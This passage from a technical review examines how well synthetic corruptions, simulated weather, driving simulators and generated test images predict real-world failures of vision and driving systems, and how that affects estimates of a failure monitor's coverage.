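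The same research group's larger benchmark, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), also concludes that synthetic corruptions can serve as a proxy. It covers 76 segmentation networks and 61 object detectors, but it tests the detectors only on synthetic corruptions, so the comparison with real weather doesn't extend to them.

### Why the correlations differ

The studies asked somewhat different questions:

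| | Taori and colleagues | Laugros and colleagues | Agnihotri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Classifying photographs | Classifying photographs | Labelling pixels in street scenes |
| Networks | Classifiers with special training, from a pool of 204 | 21, with and without special training | 26 listed combinations |
| Natural images | New photographs of similar objects | New photographs, artworks, sketches and unusual views | Night, fog, rain and snow |
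| Measure | Accuracy above the trend | Loss of accuracy | Overlap of predicted and true regions |
| Correction for ordinary accuracy | Yes | Partial | No |
| Correlation | 0.24 | 0.70 for ImageNet-C, 0.75 for the best suites | 0.76 on average |

Taori and colleagues and Laugros and colleagues both compared common distortions with ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 after fully correcting for ordinary accuracy, while Laugros and colleagues found a correlation of 0.857 between losses of accuracy on ImageNet-C and on ImageNetV2. The main reason for the difference is probably how each study corrected for ordinary accuracy. Subtracting it, as Laugros and colleagues did, removes only part of its influence if more accurate networks also tend to lose less.

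Suppose three networks score 70%, 80% and 90% on ordinary images, 40%, 50% and 60% on distorted ones, and 60%, 70% and 80% on new photographs. The distorted and new scores have a correlation of 1, but the ordinary scores predict the new ones just as well. Now suppose a fourth network, trained on noisy images, scores 80% on ordinary images, 65% on distorted ones and 70% on new photographs. Its effective robustness, the accuracy it gains beyond what its ordinary score predicts, is 15 points on the distorted images and zero on the new photographs. It ranks first of the four networks on distorted images but only ties with the second network on new photographs.

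Whether to correct for ordinary accuracy depends on what the developer wants to know. A developer who wants the network that does best on the road, for whatever reason, can use uncorrected scores, but one who wants to know whether training on noise improved a network needs the correction. Agnihotri and colleagues' results are relevant to choosing a network, but they don't show that the suite adds much to an ordinary test on clear images.

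ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs, and there is no particular reason to expect a network that handles blur well to do well on them too. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence against using artificial blur to predict failures on real blur, but better evidence that a corruption suite can't represent failures on clear, ordinary-looking images, which made up the untested class in the earlier example.

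### Rankings and failure rates

Even when models' accuracies on synthetic and real sets correlate strongly, choosing between two models by their synthetic accuracy can give the wrong answer. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. The synthetic set contains everyday and driving videos with 12 kinds of distortion, and the real set contains driving videos recorded in rain, snow and fog and at night. Across the 23 models with published scores on both sets, the correlation between overall accuracies works out at about 0.87. But Gemma 4-31B was 3.4 to 7.0 percentage points more accurate than Cosmos-Reason2-32B in all four synthetic driving conditions, and 5.2 to 7.4 points less accurate in all four real ones.

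The correlation is high largely because the models range from very weak to very strong, with synthetic scores between 54.9% and 80.3%, and almost any test would separate the extremes. Developers more often have to choose between nearly equal models, for which the synthetic ranking is much less reliable.

The same data show how hard it is to convert a synthetic error rate into a real one:

| Model | Errors in synthetic fog | Errors in real fog | Ratio |
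|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4-31B | 26.9% | 18.0% | 1.5 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-32B | 33.9% | 12.7% | 2.7 |

A developer who had measured Gemma in both conditions and applied its ratio to Cosmos would have estimated about 23% for real fog, nearly twice the true figure. He and colleagues point out that the two sets contain different scenes and questions, so unrealistic fog is only one possible cause of the difference. But a developer who tests on public images and deploys on other roads has the same mismatch between scenes.

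Thomas and colleagues compared DROID-SLAM and DPVO, two learned systems for tracking a camera's position, and found that the type of distortion can change which is more accurate. DPVO was more accurate in 30 of 43 tests with distortions that ignore the layout of the scene. DROID-SLAM was more accurate in all 33 tests with distortions that use depth or physically motivated structure, such as fog and rain.

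Thomas and colleagues then combined some effects, such as rain with a change of contrast, and compared the results with real recordings. For a rainy afternoon and a winter morning, DROID-SLAM did better in both the synthetic tests and the real recordings. For a cloudy evening, DROID-SLAM did better by 5.5 metres when brightness and contrast were changed synthetically, but DPVO did better by 10.9 metres on the real recording. They suggest that uneven light, headlights and automatic exposure may explain the mismatch. Each condition had only one real recording, made on a different route from the synthetic tests, so two correct predictions out of three are weak evidence either way.

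None of these correlations concerns a monitor. Even if a suite gave exactly the right error rate for a network in fog, it could still give the wrong detection rate for the monitor, because two sets of images with equal error rates can contain failures that a monitor detects at different rates.

### Photographs taken with real cameras

One way to make distortions more realistic is to produce them with a camera. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed them repeatedly. They switched two ceiling lamps on or off and varied the camera's light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 labelled photographs whose noise, blur and darkness come from the camera.

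Better scores on ImageNet-C did not carry over to the ImageNet-ES photographs. When Baek and colleagues added DeepAugment and AugMix to the simple digital changes used to train ResNet-50, its accuracy rose from 51.7% to 57.4% on ImageNet-C but fell from 50.4% to 49.1% on ImageNet-ES. When they replaced half the training images with camera photographs and used no digital distortions, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 55.8% on ImageNet-ES and from 51.0% to 51.8% on ImageNet-C.

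Another result in the same paper appears to conflict with this. A ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 61.4% on the photographs with manual settings, compared with 50.2% for a standard ResNet-50. But the first model was also trained on a much larger set of images, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the distortions from the effect of the extra data.

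Camera settings greatly affected accuracy. The standard ResNet-50 identified 86.3% of the original pictures, 80.1% of the photographs taken with the best manual settings, and only 32.2% of those taken with automatic exposure. Switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy under automatic exposure by less than 5 points for the networks that Baek and colleagues compared. An ordinary corruption suite wouldn't reveal this problem with exposure, because it starts from pictures that are already well exposed.

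Using a camera makes each distortion more realistic but doesn't make the mix of distortions realistic. Baek and colleagues combined every chosen sensitivity with every chosen shutter speed and aperture, and some of the photographs are so dark or bright that the object is no longer visible. A camera in a car would rarely use many of these combinations. Baek and colleagues also acknowledge that a glowing screen doesn't reflect light as a real object does.

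The follow-up set, ImageNet-ES Diverse, uses printed pictures and, according to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), six lighting conditions instead of two. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) reports that DINOv2-b, a network trained on 142 million images, scored 93.6% on the original pictures, 74.5% on the screen photographs with automatic exposure, and 44.5% on the photographs of printed pictures. Both sets were taken with a real camera, but their error rates differ by 30 percentage points, and neither rate can be used as an estimate for a camera on a car.

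### Training on the distortions

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train networks on the distortions in ImageNet-C, because they wanted to measure how networks handle unfamiliar distortions. Training on similar distortions can also defeat this purpose. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, 2021) measured the similarity between training and test distortions and found that networks did better when the two were more alike. Networks trained with several methods that had improved ImageNet-C scores did significantly worse on new distortions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C.

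Networks trained on pictures from the web have a similar advantage, even if nobody intended it. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a very large collection of web images, and easily found pictures with noise, blur, fog and compression like those in ImageNet-C. They also measured how far ImageNet-C and their own suite, LAION-C, are from LAION, using a standard distance between sets of images based on the features that a network extracts. The distance was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

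For LAION-C, Li and colleagues designed six distortions that hardly ever occur, even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third cuts it into bent vertical lines. Networks whose scores had become hard to tell apart on ImageNet-C scored very differently on LAION-C.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a large network on the six distortions to check that the distorted images still contained enough information to identify the objects. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, while accuracy on undistorted images fell slightly, from 99.8% to 99.2%. The network had learned to deal with mosaics and stickers rather than to recognise objects better in general, so its new scores are weak evidence of how it would handle a distortion it was not trained on.

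Familiar distortions are a problem only for some purposes. If a network has seen thousands of blurred photographs and now handles blur well, its low error rate on blurred images may be accurate. Coverage depends on the failures that occur, whether or not the developers foresaw them. LAION-C is a better test of how a network copes with the unfamiliar, but a distortion such as mosaic tiling is unlikely to occur when driving. Familiar distortions make a coverage estimate less reliable when a network has learned to handle artificial fog much better than real fog.

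He and colleagues observed such a divergence. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that answers questions about images and videos, on their synthetic videos, which raised its accuracy on real driving videos from 76.7% to 81.1%. Training on synthetic distortions therefore did help. But the results also depended on how they trained it:

| Training | Accuracy on synthetic validation videos | Accuracy on real videos |
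|---|---|---|
| High learning rate, half a pass through the data | 85.7% | 77.8% |
| High learning rate, two passes | 87.4% | 75.0% |
| Low learning rate, two passes | 87.3% | 81.8% |

The two versions trained for two passes score almost the same on the synthetic videos but differ by 6.8 points on the real ones. He and colleagues used separate source videos for training and validation, but this couldn't reveal the problem because both sets contained the same kinds of distortion. Validating on kinds of distortion left out of training would be a stricter check, though it would still compare one artificial distortion with another.

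Training on a suite can also distort a later test of the monitor. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 10% of people in both artificial and real fog. After training on artificial fog, it misses 1% in artificial fog and 8% in real fog. A developer who uses the suite to estimate how many failures fog causes will get an eighth of the true number. If the monitor is poor at catching failures in fog, this undercount will make the estimate of its coverage too high. The few remaining failures in artificial fog are also the ones that training did not fix, and there is no reason to expect them to resemble the failures in real fog.

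## Simulated weather and driving scenes compared with real ones

Real fog hides a distant pedestrian more than a near one. The random cloud pattern in ImageNet-C doesn't reproduce this. Weather models calculate the effect from the distance to each object, and driving simulators build the whole scene. These images look more realistic, but only a comparison with real weather or a real vehicle can show whether a system fails in the same situations in reality as in simulation.

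### Adding fog to a camera image

In clear air, a pixel records light from an object, such as a pedestrian's coat. Fog scatters some of that light away before it reaches the camera. It also scatters daylight into the camera's line of sight, adding a pale glow called air light.

To imitate this, a program first needs the distance d to whatever each pixel shows. Mirza, Buerkle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions*, used distances supplied with KITTI, a collection of clear-weather driving recordings. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, estimate them from the image itself. The program then calculates the transmission t, the share of the object's light that gets through:

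$$t = e^{-\beta d}$$

Here β is larger in thicker fog. Finally, the program mixes the pixel's clear-weather colour J with the air light A:

$$I = tJ + (1-t)A$$

With β = 0.03 per metre, fog transmits e<sup>−1.5</sup>, or about 22%, of the light from an object 50 metres away. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which transmission falls to 5%, which is about 3/β, or 100 metres in this fog. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat has a brightness of 40, the wall just behind has a brightness of 120, and the air light is 200.

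| Distance | Transmission | Coat | Wall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1 | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| 20 m | 0.55 | 112 | 156 | 44 |
| 50 m | 0.22 | 164 | 182 | 18 |
| 100 m | 0.05 | 192 | 196 | 4 |

Errors in the estimated distances cause errors in the simulated fog. If the program gives a pedestrian at 50 metres the distance of a building at 100 metres, the fog almost hides the pedestrian. A detector that misses the pedestrian has failed because of a bad distance estimate, and its monitor may react to an artefact that real fog would never produce.

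### Fog and rain in lidar data

A lidar measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) models two effects of fog on lidar. One is that the pulse loses strength on the way out and on the way back, so the echo from an object at distance R shrinks by a factor of e<sup>−2αR</sup>, where α plays the same role as β above. With α = 0.03, the echo from an object at 50 metres is 5% as strong as in clear weather.

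Fog droplets also reflect some of the lidar's light. If their echo is stronger than the object's, the lidar reports a point in mid-air. Hahner and colleagues calculate both echoes for every point in a clear-weather recording and keep the stronger one. This reproduces a pattern they observed in real fog, where false points appeared in front of open space but not in front of a nearby hill.

Because raindrops are large and far apart, *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (Kilic, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) places large drops at random along each beam. The lidar may then lose the point, record a drop instead of the object, or measure the object's distance less accurately.

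Both models simplify the physics. Hahner and colleagues assume that fog is equally thick everywhere and tune the objects' reflectivity until the echo strengths resemble those in real foggy recordings. Kilic and colleagues assume that drops are spherical and ignore the combined echo of drops close together.

The assumed droplet sizes also affect the result. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (Shinde, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) simulated strong fog in two ways with the same α. One used a standard formula to estimate the droplets' reflection from visibility, and the other calculated the reflection from a distribution of droplet sizes. The second method made the reflection about 18 times as strong. This lowered a detector's average precision for pedestrians by 1.8 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on how hard they were to see. Average precision is a score out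 of 100 that rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it makes more false detections. For cars, it changed by less than one point and sometimes rose.

In moderate fog, switching from one droplet size distribution to another lowered precision by 1.8 to 4.5 points for pedestrians and by at most 0.4 points for cars. But the switch also raised α from 0.019 to 0.026, so thicker fog may explain part of the difference. Shinde and colleagues retrained the detector for each kind of fog, so it could adapt. A detector trained only in clear weather might be more sensitive to the choice of distribution.

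### What the weather models leave out

Fog and rain affect the sensor and the scene as well as the air between them. Drops collect on the lens, other vehicles throw up spray, wet roads reflect headlights, and the camera adjusts its exposure. People also behave differently, for example by driving more slowly or walking with their heads down under umbrellas. A program that adds rain to a clear-weather recording can't reproduce these changes in behaviour, because the people in it were recorded in dry conditions.

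Some simulated collections include a few of these effects. *SCOPE* (2024) adds drops on the windscreen or lens as well as falling rain. *Adver-City* (Karvat and Givigi, 2024) includes low sun that dazzles the car's front camera. *FogDrive* (2026) applies three densities of fog to camera and lidar data but leaves radar unaffected. Its other vehicles are moved by a traffic program that uses a uniform policy. *FogDrive* recommends that developers validate any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog.

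Including an effect in a simulation doesn't show how much omitting it matters. A developer could measure this for lens drops by running one detector on the same rainy scenes with and without them. Comparisons with recordings of real rain measure only the combined effect of omitting lens drops, spray and changed behaviour, because the recordings contain all three at once. Of the effects listed here, exposure has the clearest measurement so far, from Baek and colleagues' camera experiment, although they worked indoors and without fog or rain.

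### The same detectors in simulated and real weather

Kilic and colleagues trained three lidar detectors on clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data. They tested the detectors on clear scenes, on the same scenes with three kinds of simulated rain, and on Waymo recordings of real rain. The table gives average precision for vehicles.

| Detector | Clear | Adapted fog model | Earlier rain model | LISA | Real rain |
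|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 58.4 | 50.8 | 10.6 | 28.9 | 40.0 |
| Part-A² | 64.1 | 58.8 | 11.9 | 31.8 | 48.5 |
| PV-RCNN | 63.9 | 57.4 | 11.7 | 35.4 | 42.2 |

Real rain lowered the scores by 16 to 22 points. The adapted fog model lowered them by 5 to 8, LISA by 28 to 32, and the earlier rain model by 48 to 52. A developer could therefore have estimated a loss from a third to three times the real one, depending on which model they used.

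LISA, the most detailed of the three models, also ranked PV-RCNN above Part-A², although Part-A² scored 6 points higher in real rain. The other two models ranked all three detectors correctly, but so did the clear-weather test.

This comparison can't show which model is most realistic, because the real rain fell on different scenes. Including vehicles with very few laser points, as the benchmark's stricter score does, lowers SECOND's score by 6.8 points in the clear scenes but only 0.6 in the rainy ones, so the rainy recordings probably contain few such vehicles. The amount of rain may also differ. Kilic and colleagues drew rain rates from an exponential distribution with a parameter of 0.05, which on the usual reading gives an average of 20 millimetres per hour. That is heavy rain and could explain why LISA overstates the loss. They note that a rigorous test would need the same objects in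 the same positions in clear weather and in real rain, and that no public dataset offered this.

Mirza and colleagues found closer agreement for a camera-based detector, YOLOv3. Simulated rain lowered its average precision for cars from 87.7 to 79.9 on KITTI, a relative loss of 9%. On nuScenes, another driving collection, it fell from 75.7 by day to 69.1 in real rain, also a loss of 9%. On Waymo's recordings it fell from 42.1 to 32.5 in real rain, a loss of 23%, which is much larger than the simulated loss. However, they trained a separate version of YOLOv3 for each collection, and the Waymo rain test had only 199 images. They also simulated fog, which cut precision for pedestrians from 67.3 to 23.1, but none of their collections contained real fog to compare it with.

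For street scenes, the correlations that Agnihotri and colleagues found between artificial and real weather were likewise much higher for snow than for fog.

Researchers can also test a weather model by training detectors on its output, since good imitations should improve detection in the real conditions. Hahner and colleagues trained five lidar detectors with simulated fog and tested them in real dense fog. All five got better at detecting cars, by 1.0 to 4.6 points at medium difficulty. Three also got better at detecting pedestrians, while the other two got slightly worse. The gains for cars are small compared with the gap of 31 to 39 points between the original detectors' scores in clear weather and in dense fog. But training can't restore echoes that the fog has absorbed, so a small gain doesn't mean that the simulation is poor.

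Mohamed and Huang also conclude that simulated fog is useful for training a detector before fine-tuning it on real fog. Detectors trained on a mixture of fog densities did about as well with 75% of the data as those trained on a single density with all of it.

A training gain is still an unreliable measure of realism. When Kilic and colleagues retrained their three detectors with LISA's rain, all of them improved in real rain, by 2.3 to 5.7 points. Retraining with the earlier rain model, which had exaggerated the loss most, lowered Part-A²'s score by 14.0 points but raised PV-RCNN's by 4.5, more than LISA did. Unrealistically heavy rain can evidently help train some detectors, but it would be a poor source of failures for testing a monitor.

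### Repeating simulated failures on a test track

A simulator that builds the whole scene can also test what the car does after the detector makes a mistake. For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues built a detailed virtual copy of a Californian test track. In their scenario, a self-driving car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They simulated 1,294 versions with different timings. In about 2% of them, the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres, which the researchers counted as unsafe.

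They then repeated seven versions on the real track with a full-size car and a pedestrian dummy. Five of the eight runs of versions that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and in one of these five the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of versions that were safe in simulation, 14 were also safe on the track. The exception was a near miss at 1.94 metres, where the simulation had predicted 5.85 metres.

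Simulation was therefore a good way to find dangerous situations, but the results are weak evidence of how many it would miss. It missed one of the six unsafe track runs, but Fremont and colleagues deliberately chose versions that were unsafe in simulation for about a third of their runs. Suppose simulation flags 20 of 1,000 situations and clears 980. At the rates seen on the track, about 12 of the flagged situations and 65 of the cleared ones would be unsafe, so simulation would miss 84% of the failures. That figure is probably much too high, because ten of the 15 runs that simulation cleared used versions chosen for being close to unsafe ones, and the only unsafe run of the 15, a near miss, was among those ten. If only one cleared situation in 1,000 were unsafe, simulation would miss about 7%. The estimate depends almost entirely on how often cleared situations are unsafe, and that rate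 comes from a single event.

The track results also varied from run to run. One version caused a collision in its first run and left a gap of 6.19 metres in its fourth. Fremont and colleagues list possible reasons why simulation and track results differed, including errors in the car's starting position, sparser simulated lidar data and different computer hardware. They also had to start the dummy by hand.

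A simulated failure can recur on the track for a different reason. Fremont and colleagues replayed the track data and attributed four of the six unsafe runs to planning, because the car kept switching between yielding and overtaking. They attributed one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path and one, the collision, to a failure to detect the pedestrian. A monitor that watches only the detector would have had a failure to catch in just one of the six runs. Before using simulated failures to test such a monitor, developers have to check which component failed, as well as how close the car came to the pedestrian.

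### A small car and its virtual copy

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, ran many more physical tests by using a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre indoor track. They tested three designs of steering network, training each separately for the simulator and for the physical car. They distorted the live camera images with noise, blur, artificial weather and other effects from the Hendrycks and Dietterich family. The experiment therefore compares a virtual car with a physical one under the same digital distortions, without any real weather.

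There were 285 combinations of network, distortion and strength. Counting any departure from the track as a failure, their tables imply roughly these results:

| | Physical car failed | Physical car succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car failed | 181 | 18 |
| Simulated car succeeded | 25 | 61 |

About 91% of the simulated failures recurred on the physical car, and simulation missed 12% of the physical failures. The outcomes matched in 85% of the combinations. Many of the distortions were so strong that both cars were likely to fail, so even unrelated results with the same failure rates would match about 59% of the time.

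Stocco and colleagues emphasise a stricter comparison that also considers how badly and how early the car failed. By that measure, results were equal in 58% of combinations, worse on the physical car in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. The mismatch was especially large for changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation, which caused 27 failures in 45 simulated runs and 38 in 45 physical ones. Adversarial patterns, which an attacker calculates to mislead a particular network, caused more failures in simulation (32 in 36 runs) than on the physical car (22 in 36), perhaps because noise in real images disrupts the pattern.

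The 12% can be used as u, the share of failures in untested classes, in the earlier bounds on coverage. If a monitor detected 95% of the physical failures that also occurred in simulation, it would cover between 83% and 96% of all the physical failures in this experiment. In real traffic the range could be much wider, because the distortions were not chosen to match how often real conditions occur.

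Stocco and colleagues also measured each network's uncertainty by switching off random neurons and seeing how much its steering varied. Uncertainty was generally higher on the physical car, even on undistorted images. A monitor whose alarm threshold was set in the simulator would therefore tend to raise more false alarms on the real car. Even so, among the 86 combinations that succeeded in simulation, physically testing only the half with the highest simulated uncertainty would have revealed 21 of the 25 failures that simulation missed.

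### Two simulators that disagree

Developers who can't afford physical tests sometimes check one simulator against another. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, did this with two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, for a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. They removed buildings and shadows to make the scenes as similar as possible. In each simulator, a search program produced 400 scenarios with a collision or near miss. They counted a scenario as a safety violation if the system also failed to detect the pedestrian.

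Borg and colleagues found almost the same number of violations in the two simulators, 229 in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. But when they ran each simulator's violating scenarios in the other, only 78 of the 229 PreScan violations (34%) recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 212 of the 236 Pro-SiVIC violations (90%) recurred in PreScan.

Of the 151 PreScan violations that did not recur in Pro-SiVIC, 106 were no longer even near misses, because the car and the pedestrian moved differently and stayed further apart. In the other 45, the system detected the pedestrian. The only pattern that held in both simulators was that the system failed in every scenario with the car travelling at 72 km/h or more. Neither simulator can show which of the other failures are real, and Borg and colleagues recommend testing in several simulators.

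*Two is Better Than One* (2023) combines two general-purpose simulators and prioritizes the failures that occur in both. The combination predicted a lane-keeping system's failures better than either simulator alone. However, the predicted failures occurred on a digital twin, a closely matched virtual copy of a car, so the experiment doesn't show how many would recur on a physical one. Keeping only the shared failures could also remove real ones that appear in just one simulator.

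### Realistic pictures and matching failures

A simulator can produce realistic images and still make a system fail in different situations than it would in reality. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compares four ways of testing a small car, from pure simulation to fully physical runs, and assesses actuation, perception and behaviour separately. Stocco and colleagues had already found that these can diverge. On the undistorted track, their networks' steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between the simulator and the physical car, but the physical car followed a less smooth path. They suggest that noisier images and the delay between a command and the car's response may explain this.

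Neural renderers and generative world models learn from recordings to produce images of a scene, which can make a simulation look far more realistic. To check whether the failures also match, developers can re-create a real drive in simulation, run the same detector on both versions and compare when it misses a person. Equal numbers of misses would not establish that the failures match, as the almost identical totals from PreScan and Pro-SiVIC show.

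Stocco and colleagues used a neural network to turn simulator pictures into realistic ones. They then trained a second network on the converted pictures to estimate the car's position across the track. Its estimates on real photographs were off by only 2.3 centimetres on average, so the conversion had preserved the track's position accurately. The conversion could still change which pictures a steering network fails on, because those failures can depend on details such as glare or noise that don't affect where the track is.

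## Generated edge cases and their validity

A test generator searches for failures by repeatedly changing an input and checking the network's answer until it is wrong. A corruption suite or weather model instead changes an image in a fixed way, whether or not the network then fails. The search collects failures efficiently for testing a monitor, but the network may have been right in some of these cases, and others may be cases that would never occur on a road. Even if every case is realistic, the search can produce far more failures of one type than driving would.

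### What generators change and what guides them

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compares five test generators for image classifiers. Two of them change pixels directly. DLFuzz adds faint noise to a picture, while DeepXplore changes its brightness or covers part of it with a patch. Both favour changes that push the network towards a wrong answer and activate as many of its neurons as possible. Pasting an object into a street scene also changes pixels directly, but much more visibly.

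DeepJanus changes a description of the picture rather than the picture itself. It converts a handwritten digit into curves, moves their control points, and redraws the digit. Simulators allow the same approach for whole scenes, because a program can vary each vehicle's position, speed or type.

The remaining two tools, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, use generative models, which learn to produce pictures like those in a given collection. The model turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its pictures from real ones. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step.

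Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, ran the same search with several kinds of generative model. They guided it with a fitness score:

$$F(x) = s_{\text{expected}}(x) - \max_{i \neq \text{expected}} s_i(x)$$

Here s<sub>i</sub>(x) is the classifier's confidence that picture x belongs to class i. In each round, the program keeps the 10 of its 25 pictures with the lowest F scores and replaces the other 15 with new ones, made by combining and randomly altering the latent vectors of the 10 it kept. If a picture of a teddy bear gets a confidence of 0.70 for "teddy bear" and 0.20 for the next-highest class, F is 0.50. If a later version gets 0.44 and 0.46, F is −0.02, and the search stops because the classifier is now wrong.

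This stopping rule could bias a test of a monitor. The search ends at the first wrong answer, when the classifier often still gives two classes similar scores. As with highly sensitive mutants, this favours monitors that flag low confidence.

### From an uneventful drive to a collision

Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, present Foresee, a tool that turns near misses in the CARLA driving simulator into collisions. It works as follows:

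1. A driving system completes a route without a collision. This drive is the seed.
2. Foresee uses the recorded movements to find moments when another road user crossed the car's path or came close to it. It ranks these near misses by how easily they could have become collisions.
3. For each of the top-ranked near misses, it recreates a clip of 6 or 10 seconds around that moment.
4. It makes four versions of the clip. In each, it replaces a nearby road user with a similar one or gives the nearest vehicle a random steering angle.
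5. It runs each version and reports any collision as a failure.

In one example, a slow vehicle narrowly avoids the car under test. Foresee replaces it with a faster model, and the two collide.

Naziri and Stocco tested the driving system InterFuser on 103 routes that it had completed without a collision. Using 10-second clips and up to four near misses per route, Foresee found about 94 collisions from 274 near misses.

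Some of Foresee's checks prevent artificial collisions. It makes sure that a replacement vehicle fits into the available gap. It also starts vehicles slightly above the road, because they could otherwise hit invisible objects in the simulator.

Naziri and Stocco describe the altered scenes as valid and realistic by design because the scenes stay within CARLA's limits. But the random steering angle can be anything the simulator accepts, so the nearest car may suddenly swerve into the car under test. The checks don't establish whether a careful driver could have avoided the resulting collision.

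### Whether people agree on the right answer

A generated picture is useful as a failure only if its correct label is known. Generators usually assume that a picture keeps the label it started with. Riccio and Tonella tested this assumption by asking 220 people to label generated pictures, with two people judging each one. They called a picture valid if a person could confidently assign it one of the classifier's labels.

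The results were worst for house numbers. Each tool made 100 pictures that started as the digit 5 but were no longer classified as a 5. The table leaves out pictures on which the two people disagreed.

| Tool | Valid pictures | Valid pictures still showing a 5 | Valid and still a 5, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| DLFuzz | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% | 37% |
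| Sinvad | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| DeepJanus | 61% | 9% | 5% |

Sinvad's pictures mostly looked like house numbers, but Sinvad had usually turned the 5 into another digit. If a picture now shows a 1 and the classifier reads it as a 1, the classifier is right, and so is a monitor that raises no alarm, but the test counts the monitor as missing a failure. Some of the changed pictures may still be real failures, for example if a person sees a 1 and the classifier outputs a 7, so developers need to compare the classifier's output with the picture's new label.

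The problem depends heavily on the task. For photographs of pizza, at least 83% of each tool's valid pictures kept their label.

Diffusion models produce more convincing pictures, but some are still invalid or no longer match their label. When Maryam and colleagues used larger search steps, their diffusion model produced 73 pictures meant to show pizza that the classifier got wrong. People judged all 73 valid and still saw a pizza in 63. For teddy bears, 82 of 87 pictures were valid, but only 46 kept their label. For handwritten digits, only 35 of 87 were valid, and 12 kept their label.

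*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more precise generator called HyNeA. It calculates how to adjust a diffusion model so that the picture changes little while the classifier's answer moves towards a chosen wrong one, rather than making random changes. Every HyNeA picture fooled the classifiers, and people judged that 79% had kept their label, compared with 46% for the earlier diffusion-based tool GIFTbench and 29% for the earlier GAN-based tool Mimicry. These percentages are uncertain because only 20 people gave usable answers, each saw only two GIFTbench pictures, and agreement between them was only fair.

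HyNeA also changed the output of a street-scene detector in every test, but the human assessors didn't judge these pictures. The missing check matters for a pedestrian detector because a generator could cause a "miss" by removing the person from the picture.

Keeping generated images closer to typical ones helps make them valid. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), keeping latent vectors nearer their typical values raised the share of generated digits that people accepted from 44% to 80%. But a generator restricted in this way may be less likely to produce the unusual cases that developers are often looking for.

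#### Selecting failures also selects wrong labels

A small share of wrong labels can produce a large share of the apparent failures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pictures have wrong labels, and a classifier correctly identifies 90% of the other 980, getting 98 wrong. Nearly all of the 20 mislabelled pictures also count as failures, because the right answer doesn't match the wrong label. About 17% of the apparent failures are therefore labelling mistakes. If the classifier improves to 99% accuracy on the correctly labelled pictures, it makes only about 10 real errors, and about two-thirds of the apparent failures are labelling mistakes.

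*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very difficult questions for AI models, risks favouring questions with wrong reference answers. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), the organisers rejected any question that a leading model answered correctly. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Some of these mistakes would probably exist without the selection, since even experts find such questions hard.

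A safer procedure checks validity separately from difficulty. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, found that unclear questions had caused many apparent failures in its pilot. It therefore requires each question to be clear and have only one correct answer, and uses a separate final step to keep the test hard for current models.

#### When nobody can see the answer

Riccio and Tonella's definition of validity is sensible for testing a classifier, but it can exclude cases that a monitor should catch. For *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025), Ghobari, Amini and colleagues worked with a company that looks for faults in pictures of power-grid equipment. The company adds snow to pictures from Korea to imitate Canadian winters. Ghobari and colleagues treat a complete white-out as invalid because even an expert couldn't find a fault in it.

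A pedestrian hidden by snow is still in the road, and missing that person is dangerous even if nobody could have spotted them in the picture. The monitor should react to the white-out and slow the car. Developers who added the snow to the picture know from the original that someone is there, so they can keep the case and label it correctly.

### Whether the case could occur in service

A picture can be easy to label and still be implausible. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a digitally altered picture of a dog, which people easily recognise as a dog even though it looks nothing like a real photograph. Developers often try to filter out such pictures automatically by checking whether they resemble the training data.

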